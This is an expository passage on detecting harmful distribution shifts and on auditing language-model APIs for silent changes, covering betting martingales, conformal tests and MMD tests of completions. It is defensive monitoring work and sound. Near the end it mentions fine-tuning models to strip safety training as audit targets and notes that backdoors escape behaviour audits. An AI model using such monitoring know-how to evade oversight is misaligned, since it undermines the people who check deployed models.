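accuracy on P − accuracy on Q = E[(q(x)/p(x) − 1) × 1(model is wrong)]

Here E is again the average over reference data. The result changes only if the model's mistakes become more or less common. With an error rate of 10% and a distance of 20 points, accuracy falls by 20 points if the shift only replaces inputs the model gets right with inputs it gets wrong. If the shift instead removes all the inputs the model gets wrong, accuracy rises by 10 points. Real shifts rarely match a model's mistakes this closely.

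Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a tighter limit from a search much like the Detectron's. They train a critic h that agrees with f on reference data and disagrees with it on deployment data. Apart from a correction for sample size, their bound is

error on Q ≤ error on P + (disagreement on Q − disagreement on P)

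where disagreement means the share of inputs on which f and h differ. If f has an error rate of 8% and the critic contradicts it on 3% of reference inputs and 15% of deployment inputs, the bound is 8 + 12 = 20%.

If h were the true labelling rule, its disagreements with f would be f's error rates, and the two sides of the bound would be equal. The bound therefore holds if the critic's disagreement with f rises at least as much as the true rule's does. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible because the critic is trained to increase the difference, while the true rule does not depend on f. They call the bound "almost" provable because it rests on this assumption.

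The bound can fail if training finds a poor critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that training with a poorly chosen loss can underestimate the largest possible difference. If training finds a difference of 6 points in the example instead of 12, the bound becomes 14%, which looks more precise but may be false. In the Detectron, a poor search lowers the test's power, but the limit on false alarms still holds because the reference runs use the same search.

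### A change that all these methods miss

A model decides which patients need a referral to a specialist, with an error rate of 8%. A new guideline then extends referrals to milder cases. These make up 10% of patients, and the model had confidently and correctly classified them as not needing a referral. The mix of patients stays the same, so only p(y|x) has changed, and the error rate rises to 18%.

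For the Detectron, the deployment sample is like another reference sample, so the test raises an alarm about 5% of the time. ATC still finds 8% of scores below the threshold and estimates an error rate of 8%. The critic has no difference between the samples to use, so its bound also stays near 8%. As the previous section explained, the inputs alone do not determine accuracy. Here, only new labels or knowledge of the guideline would reveal the problem.

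### Fewer alarms, but for one model only

Suppose a blood-pressure monitor starts to read 20 mmHg too high, and the deployed model does not use blood pressure. A test for harm to this model alone should not raise an alarm, avoiding an unnecessary check. But another model in the hospital may use the readings, and the faulty values may also enter the training data for the next version. A general two-sample test on blood pressure would detect the fault for every user of the data, whereas the Detectron must be calibrated separately for each model.

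A hospital could use both kinds of test, alerting the people who maintain the data when the general test raises an alarm and labelling a random sample of patients when the harmful-shift test does. With very small samples, the absence of an alarm from the harmful-shift test is only weak evidence that there is no harmful shift. In about two thirds of runs with ten CIFAR-10.1 images, the Detectron missed a shift that lowered accuracy by ten percentage points.

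Acting on an alarm can also do harm. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and the Detectron quickly raised an alarm when they showed it photographs of other people. If a hospital withdraws a model after such an alarm, the patients missing from the training data lose access to it, possibly before anyone has checked whether it works for them. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that the test should not replace collecting more diverse training data.

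## Monitoring a stream of predictions: tests valid at any time

The tests in the previous sections limit false alarms for one planned comparison, but monitoring a deployed model involves repeated comparisons. If a hospital tests an independent batch of patients every day at a significance level of 0.05 and the data distribution doesn't change, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

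Retesting all the data since launch, instead of a fresh batch, does not solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated random zeros and ones with a mean of 0.6 and computed a lower confidence bound that should exceed this mean in at most 10% of runs. The standard bound, based on a normal approximation, met this limit when they checked it at a single sample size. When they recomputed it throughout each run of 1,000 points, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the mean at least once soon passed 10%.

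A Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance. A team that wants to monitor indefinitely can instead run test number i at the level 6α/(π²i²), because these levels add up to α. But with α = 0.05, the level is only about 0.00003 by the thirtieth test, so detecting a shift takes much more data. The correction is stricter than necessary because it does not account for the data that successive tests share.

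An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee no matter how often people inspect the data or when they stop. Statisticians usually construct one by treating the test as a series of bets.

### Testing by betting

Suppose a hospital tolerates an error rate of 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model makes more errors than that. After each labelled prediction, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

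1 + λ(z − 0.10)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the stake. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this formula for any loss between 0 and 1. With a stake of 1, wealth is multiplied by 1.9 at each error and by 0.9 at each correct answer. If the true error rate is 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so wealth is not expected to grow. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale, or a test supermartingale if its expected value can also fall.

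Ville's inequality limits how often a test martingale becomes large when the null hypothesis is true:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average, so expected final wealth is at most the starting wealth of 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 1/20, expected final wealth would exceed 1. An alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.05 over the whole life of the monitor.

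If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by 0.2 × ln 1.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.9 = 0.044 per prediction. At this rate, wealth reaches 20 after about 68 labelled predictions, since ln 20 is about 3.0. Individual runs vary widely, and five errors in a row at the start are enough for an alarm. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the test needs roughly 100 labels, compared with about 70 for a single test planned for this exact shift.

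The best stake depends on the true error rate, which the gambler doesn't know. The table gives the number of labelled predictions needed for wealth to reach 20 if it grows at its average rate.

| True error rate | Stake of 1 | Best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Wealth tends to shrink | 1,400 (stake 0.22) |
| 15% | 450 | 240 (stake 0.56) |
| 20% | 68 | 67 (stake 1.11) |
| 30% | 25 | 19 (stake 2.22) |

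A gambler can adjust the stake after every result, which makes the test sensitive to both small and large shifts. The guarantee still holds as long as the gambler chooses each stake before seeing the next label.

Delayed labels only delay the bets, provided the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. If a model predicts death within two weeks, the hospital learns of deaths immediately but of survivals only after two weeks. A test that used each label on arrival would at first include only patients who died, and it could raise an alarm just because the model had missed a few of those deaths. The hospital can avoid this by waiting two weeks before using any patient's label, or by labeling a random sample.

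### Tracking the loss of accuracy

The tolerated error rate usually depends on the model's performance on reference data, which the team also has to estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the model has become worse by more than a tolerance ε, as Dolin and colleagues also propose for medical monitoring. They measure performance by the risk, or expected loss, which is the error rate if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The test computes an upper confidence bound U on the reference risk from labelled held-out data. It updates a lower confidence bound L on the deployment risk with every label or batch of labels, and raises an alarm once L exceeds U + ε.

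L must be valid at all times simultaneously, and betting provides such a bound. The analyst plays one game for each possible tolerated error rate. Each game that reaches its threshold rules out its rate, and L is the lowest rate not ruled out. If U and L each fail with probability at most 0.025, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05.

Podkopaev and Ramdas first simulated a label shift between two overlapping classes. As the share of class 1 rises from 25% to 75%, the classifier's error rate rises from about 13% to 26%. They set the tolerance at 5 percentage points and processed 2,000 deployment points in batches of 50. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, betting bounds adapt to the variance of the losses. They had more power and raised alarms earlier.

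With 1,000 reference examples, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated reference risk, so an alarm requires a rise of about 7.5 points instead of 5. If the error rate rises by 6 points, the shift is harmful by the chosen definition, but the test will probably never detect it, however many new labels arrive. Only more labelled reference data can narrow the 2.5-point gap.

Next they trained a small network on clean MNIST digits and tested it on digits that were blurred, moved within the image or scribbled over, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks like the mildest of the three changes. A general two-sample test would probably detect all three.

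In the last experiment, a classifier gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a set of candidate classes that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. The researchers added three levels of fog and tolerated a drop of 5 percentage points. Only the densest fog consistently triggered an alarm. Fog did less harm when the researchers used larger sets, which should contain the correct class 95% of the time.

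When the deployment data drift gradually, the test uses the average risk since monitoring began. This average reacts slowly to a late shift. If a model is wrong on 10% of its first 10,000 predictions and 20% from then on, its average error rate passes 15% only after another 10,000 predictions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm by the same average and aims to shorten the time to a correct alarm.

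A moving window avoids this. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) label a random sample of recent inputs and compute an anytime-valid upper bound on the risk in the window. The system runs normally only while this bound is below a chosen limit, and otherwise it abstains or hands cases to a person. Podkopaev and Ramdas, by contrast, let the model run until there is evidence that it is unsafe. Requiring evidence of safety takes more labels. With 5 errors among 100 labels, even a one-off 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 10%, and an anytime-valid one is higher.

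### Comparing two streams without labels

Betting also works for two-sample tests on inputs or model outputs. In the label-shift example, the share of patients whom the model flags rose from 17% to 31%. Each round of betting uses one reference patient and one new patient. The gambler wins the stake if the model flags only the new patient, loses it if the model flags only the reference patient, and otherwise neither wins nor loses. If nothing has changed, winning and losing are equally likely. The best stake for this shift is 37% of current wealth, and at the average growth rate, wealth then reaches 20 after about 110 pairs.

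*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) develops this idea for general data. In each round, wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(g(Y) − g(X))

where X is a reference point, Y is a deployment point, and g is a function with values between 0 and 1. The gambler learns g from earlier pairs. It could be the score of a classifier trained to separate the two samples, or a rescaled witness function from the MMD. If P equals Q, X and Y are interchangeable and the expected factor is 1 for any g. The team doesn't have to choose a sample size, because large shifts lead to an early alarm and small ones to a later alarm. However, the game uses up a fresh reference point for every deployment point.

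Conformal test martingales avoid this by comparing each new point with many earlier ones. They need no labels if the analyst first reduces each input to a suitable score, for example the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure. The test then works in three steps:

1. Rank the new score among all the scores so far and express the rank as a number p between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, these ranks are independent and uniformly distributed, with ties broken at random.
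2. Multiply wealth by a betting function f(p) that is never negative and whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One choice is 1 + η(p − ½), which wins with a positive η if new scores tend to be high.
3. Raise an alarm if wealth has reached 1/α.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that Ville's inequality limits false alarms for such a procedure, whatever the distribution of the data. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a software package for these tests. Its example uses an α of 0.001, so the alarm requires a wealth of 1,000. Compared with an α of 0.05, this makes the limit on false alarms 50 times lower, but an alarm takes about 2.3 times as long because ln 1,000 is 2.3 times ln 20.

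### Contamination of the comparison pool

After a shift, the new scores join the pool against which later scores are ranked. This contamination is worst when the shift comes early, because the pool then holds few old scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed and rise by one standard deviation. A new score then exceeds an old one 76% of the time, so its average rank, as a fraction of the pool, is initially 0.76. If monitoring began 100 scores before the shift, the average rank falls to 0.63 after 100 new scores and to 0.57 after 300, close to the 0.50 expected without a shift. If monitoring began 4,000 scores before the shift, the average rank is still 0.75 after 100 new scores.

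Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales on their simulated label shift, using a score based on the true labels. When the shift was present from the first point, the tests could not detect it, because all the data in the stream came from the same distribution. When 100 points from the reference distribution came first, the tests detected the shift in only a small fraction of runs, although it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The tests also responded similarly to slow drift whether it was harmless or harmful. Even after wealth has grown, it can fall as shifted data make up more of the earlier data with which each new point is compared.

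A fixed reference set keeps new scores out of the pool, but it is itself a random sample, so the average rank of new scores can be off even when there is no shift. With 100 reference scores, this error is typically about 0.03, and a gambler who learned to bet on it would reach a wealth of 20 after about 600 new scores.

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by subtracting a penalty from each bet's return. The penalty is proportional to the bet's size and to the possible error in the reference distribution, so the bet gains only if the average rank is further from ½ than that error could explain. At 95% confidence, the margin for this error is 0.043 with 1,000 reference scores and 0.30 with 20, so with 20 the test can detect only extreme shifts.

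Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, instead calculate the exact probability of each possible rank. Three reference scores divide the number line into four intervals, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top one, that interval is probably wide, so the second score falls there with probability 2/5 and into each of the others with probability 1/5. In general, with n reference scores, the probability that new score number t falls into a given interval is

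(1 + earlier new scores in that interval)/(n + t)

Betting against these probabilities is fair without a penalty.

The two fixed-reference methods have different guarantees. Shaer and colleagues limit the false-alarm rate to α for any reference set whose error is within the margin. The error exceeds the margin with probability at most δ, so the overall false-alarm rate can be as high as α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% if α and δ are both 0.05. Kuang and Xia limit the false-alarm rate to α on average over all possible reference sets, but it may be higher for some sets. They also prove that a test that limited the rate to α for every reference set and every distribution would detect shifts with probability at most α.

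The comparison used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, starting from the first deployment image. The score was the entropy of a classifier's outputs. The table shows how many images each test needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Test | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal martingale | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Fixed reference with penalty | Over 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |
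| Exact ranks | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Exact ranks, two combined bets | 40 | 28 | 26 |

These small reference sets are the worst case for the penalty. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, exact ranks needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than the method with the penalty.

The combined test averages the wealth of two gamblers, so its wealth is always at least half that of the better gambler. One gambler bets on higher or lower scores, and the other bets on scores moving away from the middle or towards it. When the simulated scores became more spread out around the same centre, the tests that bet only on higher or lower scores almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while the test that bets on spread and the combined test almost always did.

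A small reference set still limits the power of any such test, because even unlimited deployment data add no information about P. If the scores are normally distributed and shift by half a standard deviation, Kuang and Xia's bound limits the power to 72% with 20 reference scores, however long the test runs.

### Shifts after a long quiet period

A gambler who keeps betting while the model works well usually loses money. In the game with factors of 1.9 and 0.9, expected wealth stays at 1 when the error rate is 10%, but this average comes from rare runs with very high wealth. Typical wealth falls by about 3% per prediction, to around 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ after 1,000 predictions, and the gambler has to win back this loss after a shift.

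Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the initial wealth of 1 among an endless series of gamblers. Each gambler holds its share in cash until it starts betting, and later starters get smaller shares. Their total wealth is still a test martingale, so Ville's inequality applies. When a shift occurs, some gambler has just started and so has lost nothing on the data from before the shift.

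Liu, Prinster and Orabona use this method with the penalised ranks of Shaer and colleagues, but the same division of wealth works for the game with labels. The table shows approximately how many predictions it takes to raise the alarm after the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. The last column counts only the gambler who starts at the shift, so the actual delay would be somewhat shorter.

| Predictions before the shift | One gambler | New gambler at every prediction |
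|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 760 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 390 |

In their simulations, scores rose by one standard deviation after 4,000 observations without a shift. The new method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, while the method of Shaer and colleagues needed 245. In a test with 1,000 reference images from ImageNet, corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, and the median delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the older one. When the shift came at the very start of the simulated data, the two methods were about equally fast.

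### Ever raising a false alarm, or raising one rarely

The delays in the last column still grow, roughly with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that no test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm can avoid this, even when P and Q are known exactly. To keep that probability below 5% over an unlimited future, the chance of a false alarm in any one period must shrink, so the test must require stronger evidence as time passes.

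Classical change detection gives a weaker guarantee, a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm (the average run length). A simple version resets the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is equivalent to starting a new test at every prediction and stopping when any test raises an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result that with a threshold of 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 predictions before a false alarm, so the threshold has to be much higher.

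For an average of at least 10,000 predictions before a false alarm, the threshold must be 10,000. When the error rate then rises to 20%, an alarm takes about 210 predictions, whether the shift comes after a week or after ten years. However, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows this for conformal ranks. With its betting function, each rank in a run of ranks above ¾ multiplies wealth by more than 5/4, so a run of 14 would push wealth past 20. Such a run will occur by chance if monitoring continues for long enough.

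Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm suits a monitor whose alarm has serious or final consequences, such as withdrawing a medical device or failing a model in a trial. This approach is also easier to defend to a regulator, because a 5% limit covers the whole monitoring period. Controlling the average run length suits a permanent service in which staff investigate each alarm and restart the monitor. One false alarm a year may be acceptable there, and it is more important to detect a shift quickly, even after many years of normal use.

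### Daily and weekly cycles

All these guarantees assume that the null hypothesis is true, and in many streams it is false even when nothing is wrong. A hospital has fewer planned operations at weekends, and a street camera produces dark images every night. Suppose half of a camera's reference images are from the day and half are from the night, and every night image scores above the overall median. During the night, ranks are then uniform between ½ and 1. With the bet 1 + (p − ½), wealth reaches 20 after about 14 independent night images. The alarm is correct, because these images do differ from the reference set, but it goes off every evening even though nothing is wrong.

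Even without a cycle, consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, so a gambler can win by betting that the next rank will be close to the last one. The team can reduce this problem by using only frames far apart in time.

Tests on labels can handle some cycles, depending on the null hypothesis. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% during the day and 14% at night, makes as many predictions at night as during the day, and the tolerated rate is 10%. Timans and colleagues require the expected loss to stay within the limit at every step, so their null hypothesis is false every night. Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the limit to the average risk since monitoring began. If monitoring starts in the morning, this average never exceeds 9.5%, so their null hypothesis is true. Their test allows the risk to vary over time, but it requires independent predictions. The hospital has to decide whether the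 lower error rate during the day can offset the higher one at night.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) adds a context variable, such as the time of day, to each data point. The distribution of this variable is allowed to differ between reference and deployment data. The detector should respond only to differences that a change in context doesn't explain, so it compares the reference and deployment distributions for the same context.

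Suppose a camera model makes low-confidence predictions on 10% of day images and 30% of night images. The table shows the share of low-confidence predictions in the reference data and in two deployment batches. In the second batch, a dirty lens has raised the share by 8 percentage points for both day and night images.

| Data | Night images | Unsure by day | Unsure at night | Unsure overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
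| Reference | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Winter, camera working | 90% | 10% | 30% | 28% |
| Summer, dirty lens | 10% | 18% | 38% | 20% |

An ordinary test on the overall share would raise an alarm in winter, when nothing is wrong, and miss the dirty lens in summer. A context-aware test compares day with day and night with night, so it can avoid both mistakes. In a permutation test with two contexts, the analyst shuffles images only within each context.

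The choice of context determines which changes the test ignores. If a hospital uses age as the context, the test will not respond when the patient population gets older, even if the model does poorly on older patients. Cobb and Van Looveren also suggest using the model's predictions as the context. The test then ignores changes in how often each class is predicted and looks for changes in the inputs within each predicted class. If deployment labels are available, the team can test directly for concept shift by using the inputs as the context and comparing the labels. In every case, the reference data must include the contexts that occur in deployment. For example, a camera team with no snowy reference images cannot tell whether a snowy image is unusual for snow.

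*WATCH* (2025) uses weighted conformal martingales that adapt to mild covariate shift as the data arrive and raise an alarm for concept shift or for inputs far outside the reference data. The team doesn't have to name a context in advance, but a slow change in the population may not trigger an alarm.

A context-aware permutation test run every day at the 0.05 level still has a 79% chance of a false alarm within 30 days. Shekhar and Ramdas extend their betting test to distributions that change over time, which offers a way to combine betting with comparisons within contexts. Each round can pair a new image with a fresh reference image from the same hour and season. The bet is then fair as long as the two distributions agree for that hour and season, so nightfall alone does not give the gambler an expected profit.

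## Language models behind an API: testing whether outputs have changed

Many companies use a language model through an API, an interface that receives their prompts and returns text. They cannot inspect the model, and the provider may compress, retrain or replace it without telling them. Faults can also change the answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that these faults went undetected for weeks.

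The previous sections covered changes in the inputs to a fixed model. Here the customer keeps the prompts the same and tests whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The reference sample contains completions from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same API at an earlier date. The deployment sample contains the API's current completions to the same prompts.

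### A kernel for text

The test uses the MMD, the distance based on average similarities, with a kernel that compares two completions only if they answer the same prompt:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 1(x = x′) × h(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are prompts and y and y′ are completions. The first factor is 1 for identical prompts and 0 otherwise, so the test in effect computes an MMD for each prompt and averages the results. For h, Gao and colleagues use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where both completions have the same token (a word or part of a word).

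Suppose the prompt is "Lisbon is" and each word is one token. The reference model returns "a large old city" and "a large port city", while the API returns "the capital of Portugal" and "the largest port city". The table shows how many positions match.

| | a large port city | the capital of Portugal | the largest port city |
|---|---|---|---|
| a large old city | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| a large port city | – | 0 | 2 |
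| the capital of Portugal | – | – | 1 |

The similarity is 3 within the reference sample, 1 within the API sample and 0.75 on average between them, so the estimated MMD² is 3 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 2.5.

A permutation test then shuffles the labels that record whether each completion came from the API or the reference model. If the auditor collects a fixed number of completions per prompt from each source, the labels should be shuffled only within each prompt. Otherwise a shuffled sample could contain mostly completions about Lisbon, which cannot happen in the real samples. Gao and colleagues draw the prompts at random for each sample, so they can shuffle all prompt-completion pairs together. In their main experiments, instead of shuffling, they drew many pairs of samples from the reference model to estimate how large the MMD gets by chance.

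The Hamming kernel is not characteristic, because the MMD computed with it depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. If a model used to write "hot tea" and "cold beer" equally often and now writes "hot beer" and "cold tea" equally often, the MMD is still zero. A kernel that equals 1 for identical completions and 0 for all others would detect this change, but long completions are rarely identical. With Llama-3 8B and small samples, the test using this kernel had a power of only 4% to 5%.

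### Power against each alteration

Gao and colleagues prompted models with 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. Each sample had 250 completions, an average of 10 per prompt. At a significance level of 0.05, the median power was 77.4%. The table shows, for six models, the power to detect watermarking, which slightly biases word choice so that a provider can recognise its own text, and quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. The last column compares the original model with itself.

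| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The same alteration can be obvious in one model and undetectable in another. A change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights was generally hard to detect, even with larger samples. Fine-tuning, or further training, was easier to detect. After a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected it in more than half of runs, even when the examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

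APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, so an auditor may have to compare completions character by character. Comparing characters instead of tokens lowered the test's power to detect 4-bit weights in Llama-3 8B from 93% to 38%, but using 50 completions per prompt raised it to 100%. With 10 completions per prompt, the character-level test always detected a replacement from a different model family. For replacements within the Llama family, its power ranged from 53% to 100%.

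A provider may also send only part of its traffic to another model, for example when its servers are busy. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed completions from 8-bit copies into those from the original 70B models. When the copies supplied 20% of the completions, the test's power fell to about its false-alarm rate. As with the partly altered images earlier, a diluted change is much harder to detect, and at 20% the test needs roughly 25 times as many completions as for a full replacement.

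### An audit of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, each serving one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had released. Since an honest provider might run either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, a test rejected only if the endpoint's completions differed from those of both versions at the 0.01 level. The researchers counted an endpoint as different if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected.

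Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from the released weights: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed, but the researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication. Testing one endpoint with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

The result can depend on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B endpoint differed in 4% of tests with Wikipedia prompts but in all tests with programming tasks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the method to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. If a change affects one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 25 prompts has a 2.5% chance of including an affected one.

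A detected difference also doesn't always mean worse answers. With the original 32-bit weights, Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the programming tasks. The four endpoints for this model that failed the audit solved 68% (Fireworks), 52% (Amazon), 26% (Groq) and 6% (Perplexity). The 16-bit version, which counts as legitimate in the audit, solved only 39%. Across all comparisons, accuracy tended to differ more when the MMD was larger, but the relation was moderate (R² = 0.39) and accuracy could change in either direction.

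The test also does not identify what changed. A rejection can come from a different temperature too, which is the setting that controls how random the completions are. When Gao and colleagues changed the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, the test detected the difference in at least 97% of runs. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that providers often set the temperature or add instructions without documenting it, so comparing an API with a single reference setup confuses these legitimate choices with a replaced model.

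An audit can be designed to ignore changes in settings. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78% of model replacements and 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of changes in reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so a flag does not prove that the provider replaced the model.

### Cheaper tests on a single token

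Detecting a small change in a model's probabilities from its text alone takes many answers. If the probability of a word rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a test that compares how often the word appears needs about 39,000 answers per sample to detect the change with 80% power. Some APIs also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which show such a change almost directly. These values still vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size, so a two-sample test is necessary.

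Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" ten times for each sample and request one token of output. Their test statistic is

S = average over tokens of |ā − b̄|

where ā and b̄ are a token's average log probabilities in the two samples. A permutation test gives the p-value. When they deleted a small share of a model's weights, this test reliably detected the loss of about 0.1% of them, while the string-kernel test needed a loss of half.

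Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the others, the 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. If the scores of these two tokens differ by g, the higher-scoring one has a probability of

1/(1 + exp(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose a small change to the model raises g from 0 to 0.05. At T = 1, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51, but at T = 0.01 it rises from 0.50 to 0.99. If g had been 1 at the start, the probability at T = 0.01 would be practically 1 before and after, and the change would be invisible.

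To find suitable prompts, the method sends many short ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers don't all start with the same token. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. Each later check needs only three new answers per prompt.

The table compares the cost of hourly checks for a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The AUC, called AUROC in the chest X-ray section, measures how well the test statistic separates changed models from unchanged ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The two studies used different sets of models and changes.

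| Test | Study | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 2025 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| String kernel | 2025 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 2025 | 0.878 | $332 |
| First tokens of near-tied prompts | 2026 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| String kernel at temperature 0 | 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |

The AUCs for log probabilities and algebra questions have overlapping confidence intervals, so the two differ more clearly in cost. Both cheap tests can miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers stop earlier.

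In the 2025 study, researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Hourly tests at the 0.05 level would produce about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they used a much stricter threshold of 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Two of the providers they asked did not reply, and two others declined to give details, so it is unknown how many of the alarms were correct.

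The 2026 study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

### Testing a behaviour with a tolerance

A researcher repeating an experiment needs to know about any change in a model, but a company running a chatbot may not mind if the wording changes, as long as the answers don't become more toxic. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) therefore score each answer between 0 and 1 for one property, such as toxicity, and compare the scores.

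Their test is a series of bets, as in the previous section, so an auditor can stop at any time. For each prompt, let b be the score of the original model's answer and b′ the score of the current model's answer. The auditor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/exp(ε)

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores to make the bets profitable. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable distance between the two distributions of scores. This distance is the highest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can reach. If it is at most ε, the numerator is at most 1 + ε on average. Since exp(ε) is never smaller than 1 + ε, wealth is not expected to grow, and the usual limit on false alarms applies.

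Richter and colleagues first set ε to 0 and fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs. When it compared a model with itself, it gave a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

To choose a tolerance above zero, they measured the distance that a harmless change produces. Changing the sampling settings moved Llama-3's toxicity scores by 0.0038. With 0.0038 as the tolerance, the test still detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. With much larger tolerances, it detected none of them. One of the five, whose training tasks included turning code into text and detecting stereotypes, had still become more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse fewer requests.

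In a second experiment, they scored translations and set the tolerance to the difference between simple prompts and prompts with examples. They then compared Llama-3 with Aya-23, a model trained for many languages. The test nearly always raised an alarm within 100 samples, even though Aya-23 translated much better. An alarm therefore means the scores have changed by more than the tolerance, in either direction. A company that only wants to know about a decline can use the bets on a model's error rate from the previous section to test whether the average score has fallen.

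The method needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which is hard to find for behaviours such as deception. It also misses changes in any behaviour that the auditor doesn't score. Richter and colleagues add that it is not designed to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

### Changes in the users' prompts

All these audits keep the prompts fixed, so changes in what users ask do not affect the results. Comparing logged answers from two months would mix changes in the questions with changes in the model. Suppose a support chatbot writes 200 words about refunds and 50 words about anything else. If refunds go from 10% to 40% of questions, the average answer grows from 65 to 110 words, although the model answers each question as before.

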